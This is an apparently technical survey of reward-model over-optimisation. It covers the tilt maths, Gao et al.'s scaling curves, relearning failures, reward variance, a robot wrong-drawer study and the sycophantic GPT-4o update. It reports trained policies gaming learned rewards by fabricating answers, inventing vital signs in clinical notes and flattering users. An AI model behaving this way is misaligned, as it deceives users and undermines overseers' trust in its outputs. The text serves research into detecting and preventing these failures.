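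If the hypothesis is right, a reward model trained on more of the judge's reasoning should be harder to exploit. Ye and Benton's results fit that prediction. Liu, Yu and colleagues' rubrics fit it less well, because they gave the reward model more information and improved its agreement with the judge but did not prevent over-optimisation. The hypothesis could still hold if a rubric leaves out too much, but it has no measure of compression that would settle this in advance. It is therefore more useful for finding where information gets lost than for predicting which reward model will fail.

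Wang and colleagues go further and call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under information bottlenecks. Ye and Benton's largest trace copies are evidence against a strong reading of that claim. Although these copies were compressed versions of the judge, the judge scored policies trained against them as highly as policies trained on the judge directly. Regular refreshes and limited run lengths probably helped, and the result might not hold with much longer training.

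The framework is most useful here for separating two stages of compression. A judge's scores are an imperfect summary of what people want, and the reward model is an imperfect summary of the judge. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about AI feedback, in which the policy trains on a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values. Longer traces and more frequent refreshes reduce only the loss between the judge and the reward model.

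## Why can a reward model that is right on average mislead the policy trained on it?

A reward model can closely match the slow judge on a test set and still mislead the policy trained on it. The test averages the model's errors over typical outputs, but training pushes the policy toward the outputs with the highest rewards, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

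### How selection favours errors

Write the learned reward as the slow score plus an error:

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + e(x, y)

A reward model is right on average if its error e averages zero over the starting policy's outputs. The simplest way to optimise against it is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Because the reward is the sum of the slow score s and the error e, the output that is kept tends to have both a high slow score and a large positive error.

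Suppose the slow scores and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the reward, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected reward is 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Slow scores and errors vary equally, so on average half of that 3.5 is error. The winner's expected slow score is therefore about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the slow judge had chosen.

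For independent normal errors in general,

expected slow score, given reward r = r × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

These errors shrink the gain from selecting harder but don't reverse it. The output with the highest reward out of 10,000 has an expected reward of about 5.4 and an expected slow score of about 2.7. Halving every reward would make the rewards match the expected slow scores without changing which output ranks highest. Regression tends to shrink the rewards automatically, because squared error is lowest when the reward equals the average slow score of all the outputs the model can't tell apart.

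The gain can become a loss if the errors are negatively correlated with the slow scores. The numerator in the formula becomes Var(s) + Cov(s, e) and the denominator becomes Var(r). The expected slow score therefore falls as the reward rises whenever Cov(s, e) is below −Var(s). For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with the slow scores, the best of 100 outputs has an expected reward of 3.4 and an expected slow score of −1.1. A developer could easily catch this reward model, because its rewards would fall as the slow scores rose on any random sample.

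An error is harder to catch when it depends on a feature that hardly varies in the labelled outputs. Suppose nearly all the labelled answers are about 400 words long. For every extra 100 words of padding, the slow judge would subtract 1 point, but the reward model adds 2. This mistake barely affects the reward model's scores on the labelled answers, but a policy that learns to pad its answers to 1,400 words gains 20 points of reward and loses 10 points from the slow judge.

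### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can also fail when errors are independent of quality, if extreme errors are common enough. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

Suppose an output has a reward of 7, which is the sum of its slow score and an error. If slow scores and errors are both standard normal, an even split of 3.5 each is about 200,000 times as likely as a slow score of 0 and an error of 7. If the errors instead follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, a slow score of 0 and an error of 7 is about 40 times as likely as the even split, so a very high reward is mainly a sign of a very large error.

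In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the reward model's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They prove that if a developer keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, the average quality of those outputs approaches the average without selection as the threshold rises without bound.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't rule out the same failure. Suppose the starting policy's rewards follow the t-distribution above, so that about one output in a billion earns more than 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by more than 1. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.013. If it instead produces outputs that earn more than a million, once in a million tries, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to about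 0.00003. Average quality hardly changes in either case, because the policy nearly always behaves as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, but not that training would find them. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing.

They also proved that if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets expected quality grow without limit.

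Their experiments suggest that current reward models are light-tailed. Rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, looked approximately normal on 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that earned unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme rewards may exist. Developers can remove the heavy tail by limiting the range of rewards. For example, a copy that gives marks out of 100, like Ye and Benton's trace copies, can't produce an error of 1,000.

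Light-tailed errors can still mislead the policy if they are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the reward model makes no errors on outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean. On the ordinary outputs in between, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest rewards go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The limit appears to be 1, because the better ordinary outputs need smaller errors to reach a high reward, but in either case harder selection stops producing excellent outputs.

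In experiments, real quality eventually falls as optimisation continues, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and quality, and suggest that features that earn an undeserved reward may also make an output worse.

### How a rare error becomes common

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

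π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. It multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β:

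π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

Suppose a policy gives an honest answer 999 times in 1,000 and a fabricated one once. The slow judge would give the honest answer 0.5 and the fabricated one 0. The reward model scores the honest answer correctly but gives the fabricated one 1, so its average error over the starting policy's answers is 0.001. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of fabrication by e⁵, or about 148, and the policy fabricates 13% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The policy then fabricates 96% of the time, and the average score the slow judge would give its answers falls from 0.5 to about 0.02.

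Making a fabrication a thousand times rarer makes the average error a thousand times smaller, but it only halves the β at which the policy fabricates half the time. That β is 0.072 for a fabrication that appears in one in a thousand responses before training, and 0.036 for one that appears in one in a million. The effect on β is small because β depends on the logarithm of the fabrication's initial frequency.

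Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated the tilt for a real model's probabilities. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At β = 0.25, the tilt raised this error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 true labels on answers drawn from the starting policy still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct.

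*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses an example with five possible outputs to show how training can help before it does harm. The first four columns of the table give Wahi's outputs, starting probabilities, true rewards (here called slow scores) and the rewards from a faulty reward model. The last two columns show the results of applying the tilt formula.

| Output | Starting probability | Slow score | Learned reward | Probability at β = 0.17 | Probability at β = 0.05 |
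|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 13% | 0% |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 55% | 20% |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6% | 33% |

This reward model is almost exactly right on average. The learned reward averages 0.300 over the starting policy's outputs, and the slow score averages 0.309. The model correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of those outputs. Its serious mistakes are on d and e.

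At first, training mostly moves probability from a and b to c, the best output, and the average slow score rises to about 0.67. As β falls further, probability shifts to d and e. By β = 0.05, the average slow score has dropped to 0.40, while the average learned reward has risen to 0.92. With best-of-n sampling, the average slow score peaks at about 0.68 and then falls even lower, approaching 0.10 as n grows. This happens because a large enough sample nearly always contains e, which has the highest learned reward.

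Wahi also tries a second reward model, which gives the common output a reward of 0.90. With this model, the slow score declines from the start. The second model would fail an ordinary accuracy test because it over-scores half of the policy's outputs. The first model would probably pass, which makes it more dangerous in practice.

The size of an error matters less than where it falls, since a constant added to every reward cancels out here too. A limit on KL divergence offers some protection against uneven errors. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average over-scoring can grow during training by at most

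M × √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2)

With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 1, which covers the whole range of possible errors, so it no longer guarantees anything.

These calculations assume that training reaches the ideal tilted policy, but Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same pattern when they actually trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rated notes for completeness and scored those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured, too highly. They revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes from the starting policy, few of which would contain invented vital signs, and trained the policy against the revised judge. The completeness score rose, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs went from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality according to a stronger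 model fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The stronger model stood in for physicians, so the quality figures depend on its judgment too.

### Why low error doesn't guarantee low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved that a general version of this problem exists in tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over some distribution of data, divided by the range of the true reward. They then take a policy that is optimal for the learned reward and measure its regret, which is how far its true return falls below the best possible return, as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst possible returns.

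A low enough average error guarantees low regret if every combination of state and action has some probability of appearing in the data. If a combination makes up a share p of the data, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε / p on it. So ε has to be small compared with the rarest combination's share. If a combination appears once in a million examples, the reward model can be completely wrong about it and still have an average error of one in a million.

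A reward model with low average error can still make a bad policy optimal, and the proof is short. For any error level ε, suppose a bad policy's states and actions together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give the maximum reward to everything this policy does, be correct everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε. The bad policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal according to the reward model.

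Better data collection can't always prevent this. Suppose a task has more than 1/ε bad policies with no states or actions in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most one, so at least one of them has a share below ε. At an error level of 1%, 101 such policies guarantee a blind spot under any distribution of data, and there are far more than 101 ways to write a bad contract.

Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist under regularisation, and the tilt formula shows why. An output with starting probability p dominates once its learned reward exceeds the others' by roughly β × ln(1/p). If that excess is an error, it adds only p × β × ln(1/p) to the average error, an amount that approaches zero as p does. When p is one in a million and β is 0.1, it adds about 0.0000014.

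These worst-case results show that a reward model can have low error and still be harmful, but nobody has shown that ordinary training tends to produce one like that. In the proof, the errors are placed where they do the most damage, while a real reward model's errors may be scattered or may make it score unfamiliar outputs too low. Still, one kind of output that the reward model scores far too high is enough to mislead the policy if the policy can find it, and low average error on the labelled data can't rule that out.

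Dandapanthula and colleagues give a bound that separates the two things a developer would need to control:

regret ≤ (1 / 2β) × coverage factor × variance of the error on the labelled outputs

Regret here includes the KL penalty. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a trained policy to its probability in the labelled data. The maximum is taken over all outputs and over the policies trained on the reward model, on the slow score, and on mixtures of the two. In the fabrication example at β = 0.05, fabricated answers go from 0.1% of the labelled data to 96% of the policy's outputs, so the factor is more than 950. More careful fitting reduces the variance, but only labelling outputs the policy will move towards can reduce the coverage factor. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* describes earlier finite-sample guarantees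 that also depend on how well the data cover the target policy.

### Reward models that fail to train a second agent

Distribution shift can also affect a reward model that has already trained one policy successfully. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents and reward models together in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, then froze each reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent scores poorly on the true reward even though the original agent scored well.

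McKinney and colleagues included HalfCheetah among their tasks, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of feedback, from 1 million total steps to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agents performed better but the new ones performed worse. In a run with 8 million steps, almost all the comparisons involved good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about bad or mediocre movement, which is how a new agent moves at first.

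The cause is easier to see in a simpler task, where an agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward models saw few examples from outside it and sometimes gave unfounded high rewards to places there. The original agents stayed in the room and did well. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures because it lowered the unfounded rewards.

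Both tasks are much simpler than judging text, and longer training of the original agent did not make relearning noticeably worse in the researchers' small grid worlds. Ye and Benton's story graders from the second and third rounds also trained new policies successfully. Those graders were trained on the starting policy's stories as well as later ones. The new policies began from the same starting policy, so the graders' training data covered both early and late stages of training. A reward model trained only on polished work may be a poor guide for a less capable policy, which limits how freely developers can reuse slow scores.

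### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Even a reward model with no ranking errors can train a policy poorly. Accuracy usually means the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that training speed depends on a different quantity, the variance of the reward over the outputs the policy is likely to produce:

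reward variance = average over y drawn from π of (r(x, y) − average reward)²

Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this kind of training, make an output more likely when its reward is higher than the others'. If three likely outputs get rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but the policy has little difference in reward to learn from. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give the same ranking with 900 times the variance.

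Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives are all small, so the gradient can't grow quickly as training proceeds. The bound applies to language models that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. Another theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. It shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in that proof trains the policy faster because it gives one very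 good output a much higher reward than everything else.

To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. They made another by shrinking the differences in true reward between outputs while keeping the ranking, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. On the same scale, the true reward had a variance of 0.26. The ordinary learned models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63, but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

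After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses, so inaccurate rewards with high variance are risky for long runs even though they are attractive for short ones.

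This matters when distilling slow judgments because regression reduces the variance of the scores whenever the reward model lacks information the judge had. The reward model that gave 75 to every lively treaty answer has zero variance among those answers. A reward model trained on comparisons can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs its policy usually produces.

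Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's outputs but give nearly the same reward to everything a stronger policy writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. A developer who switches to a new starting policy needs to test the reward model again on that policy's outputs, measuring both how well it ranks them and how far apart it scores them.

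## How far can training go before real quality falls?

A policy usually improves for a while before over-optimisation sets in, so a developer who knew where quality peaked could stop training near that point. Finding the peak requires measuring real quality many times during a run, which takes more judgments than slow judges can supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of people. Most later measurements of over-optimisation follow its design, though newer work has changed some of the conclusions.

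### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early assistant. The experiment had three stages:

1. A policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher score became the winner. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons and set aside a tenth of them for testing.
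2. Proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the winners.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimised against a proxy, through either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and the gold model scored the results.

This is a distillation experiment, because a small model learns to reproduce the preferences of a larger gold model. Quality here means the gold model's score, so any fall in that score must come from the copying or from how the policy uses the copy. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

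### The two curves

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The values differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

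The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, where the gold score is α² / 4β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gold score of 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is conventionally calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the number of samples at each point on the curve:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
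|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers the gold score by 0.09, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. Because the peak is so flat, overshooting it does little harm, but it is also hard to locate. If slow scores still have a standard deviation of 1, a developer would need about 1,000 of them at each of the two points to detect a drop of 0.09 with reasonable confidence.

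Reinforcement learning can go much further past its peak, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that continues, the formula implies that a run twice as long as one that stops at the peak loses about 39% of the peak gain, and a run 2.7 times as long loses all of it. The number of steps before the peak varies widely between set-ups. For example, Ye and Benton's score-only copies failed within 200 steps.

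The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scored of 100 described a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. The highest-scored of 30,000 described a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

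KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, though its gold score eventually peaked higher. A developer therefore can't apply a safe divergence measured with one method to another.

### Larger copies and more labels

With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size, while α hardly changed. In the best-of-n example above, halving β with α unchanged would double the highest gold score to 2.5 and move the peak from a divergence of 6.25 to 25. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to distribution shift, so they read a lower β as a sign that larger proxies are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

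The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't over-optimise sooner than the smaller one. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and both are tiny by current standards.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. A developer with few slow scores therefore can't make up for the shortage by training on them for longer. The 2,000 threshold may not hold for copies trained on grading traces.

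In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a similar result using openly available models, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. A penalty large enough to prevent over-optimisation of a single proxy also reduced performance significantly. Over-optimisation appeared whether or not they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

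Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of refreshing the reward model. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, refreshing raises the final gold score by

β × d × log k

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate can't hold for very short stages, and they didn't test it. The estimate also covers only the part of the loss that β describes. The ordinary loss from random errors remains however often the developer refreshes the proxy.

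Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but real quality still falls if training goes too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

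### How far a given amount of data allows a policy to move

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from an idealised model in which each possible output has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K. A share p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that

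gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula contains two limits, and the smaller one applies. The limit set by K holds even for a policy with perfect knowledge of the gold reward, because reaching rarer and better outputs requires moving further from the starting policy. The limit set by M depends on how many outputs the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. The labels contain no information about other outputs, so the data can at best identify the best of the relevant ones. The best of N normal draws is no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can achieve a gain of the same order, with exact or noisy labels.

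The achievable gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}), so it increases very slowly with M. Going from 100 labels to 10,000, the two figures in the earlier budget example, doubles log M. When labels are the limit, this raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They selected from these responses by best-of-n sampling or by applying the exponential tilt, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

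Across proxy sizes, selection methods and noise levels, the formula explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n sampling, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weak evidence for the square root. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted both larger proxies significantly better than log M did, but with noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

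The design also doesn't separate the number of labels from the number of prompts or the length of training. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each proxy went through its data once in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one training step and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. A developer can't tell from this experiment whether to buy more judgments on the same prompts or the same number on new ones.

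The theory suggests letting the policy move until K is about log(pM). With 10,000 comparisons, this limit is 9.2 if every output is relevant to every prompt and 4.6 if 1% are. A thousand times as many comparisons would add 6.9. But nobody knows p for a real task, and the experiments measured the height of the peak without testing whether this rule locates it. They also didn't include training a policy, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than selection does. Coste and colleagues reached a divergence of 8.4 by choosing the best of 12,500 outputs, but plotted reinforcement learning runs up to 150. A limit of 9.2 could stop such a run long before its best point.

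The formula also doesn't describe how quickly quality falls after the peak. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available comparisons, so optimising it never lowers the gold reward on average. Real proxies make systematic mistakes about unfamiliar outputs, and those mistakes cause the fall. Gao and colleagues' β is still the more useful measure of how quickly quality falls.

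### A rising average that hides a growing failure

All of these studies measure quality by an average gold score. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where such an average keeps rising while the policy gets worse in one specific way. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of the attempt against the instruction. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the robot completed the task.

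| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opens the wrong drawer instead | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in errors. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, training had no net benefit.

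A standard accuracy test wouldn't have caught the problem either. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, that fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that made little progress, which Robometer scored correctly.

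The tilt formula from the previous section explains why the wrong-drawer failures multiplied. When optimisation is weak, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all outcomes. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both replaced low-scoring failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

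Under stronger optimisation, the outcomes with the highest rewards come to dominate. Luo and colleagues used a more restricted form of training in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. In two runs, wrong-drawer failures replaced successes and the success rate fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A failure that grows alongside success can therefore be an early stage of ordinary over-optimisation that is not yet visible in the average.

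The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, and the policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2% of another 120. The success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%. In another simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a similar one alone. Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised how often the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two.

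These predictions come from a test that developers could adapt to slow judgments. A judge labels a few hundred of the starting policy's outputs by type of failure, and the developer checks whether the reward model scores any type of failure higher than the outputs it would replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts per test, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they were made before training.

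Its main weakness is that somebody must anticipate the failure, and the starting policy must already produce it often enough to measure. An invented clause that appears in one contract in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 500. The evidence also comes from two robot tasks with a few easily recognised outcomes. Failures in written work are harder to sort into types, and a single report may contain several.

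### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

Laboratory studies of over-optimisation can compare proxy scores with gold scores, but a deployed product may have no trusted score for comparison. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

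According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

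Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model's offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

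The user trial was a weak check because it shared a measure with the reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the results it checks in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to earn those clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no numerical evidence to weigh against the favourable numbers.

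OpenAI found the problem after release. It completed the rollout on 25 April and monitored early use, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The reward signals in this case were not slow judgments, since a user can click a button in a second without checking the answer or considering whether agreement will help them later. The episode is therefore evidence about learned rewards in general, but not about whether a copy of careful judgments would have failed in the same way. It also isn't a clean example of Gao and colleagues' curve, because OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards and didn't report training for too long on an old one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment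 and published no experiment that removed only the new signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

### What a gold model can stand in for

A gold model can score tens of thousands of outputs at every stage of training, which no panel of slow judges could do. It always gives the same output the same score, so small changes in quality are visible. It is well suited to measuring how much a copy loses relative to its original and how that loss depends on model size, labels and optimisation. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers make the gold model larger than its proxies because human preferences are presumably too complex for a proxy to capture in full.

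The larger size of Gao and colleagues' gold model is only a rough substitute for deliberation. The model scored each response in a single pass, like its proxies, and had no assistant to consult, so the compute gap between it and its proxies was smaller than the gap between an hour-long judgment and a proxy copying it. The measured curves may therefore be too optimistic about copies of slow judgments. They may also be too pessimistic, because the proxies learned only which response won each comparison, not the reasons. No published experiment has fitted these curves using people's hour-long deliberation as the gold measure.

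People disagree with each other and with themselves, while a fixed model gives the same answer the same score every time. Randomly flipping a quarter of the model's labels imitates this disagreement, but random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset. A shared human preference for confident or flattering answers does not cancel out, so the proxy learns it.

Another concern is that gold and proxy models are often closely related. Gao and colleagues built all of theirs on GPT-3, and they warn that correlation between reward models might make their results differ from those with real people. If both models overrate the same kind of output, the gold score keeps rising while people would judge the outputs to be getting worse. A stronger judge can expose some of these errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used one to show that a policy had learned to satisfy its training judge without writing better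 answers. But the stronger judge may have weaknesses of its own, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the judge rewarded invented usage policies.

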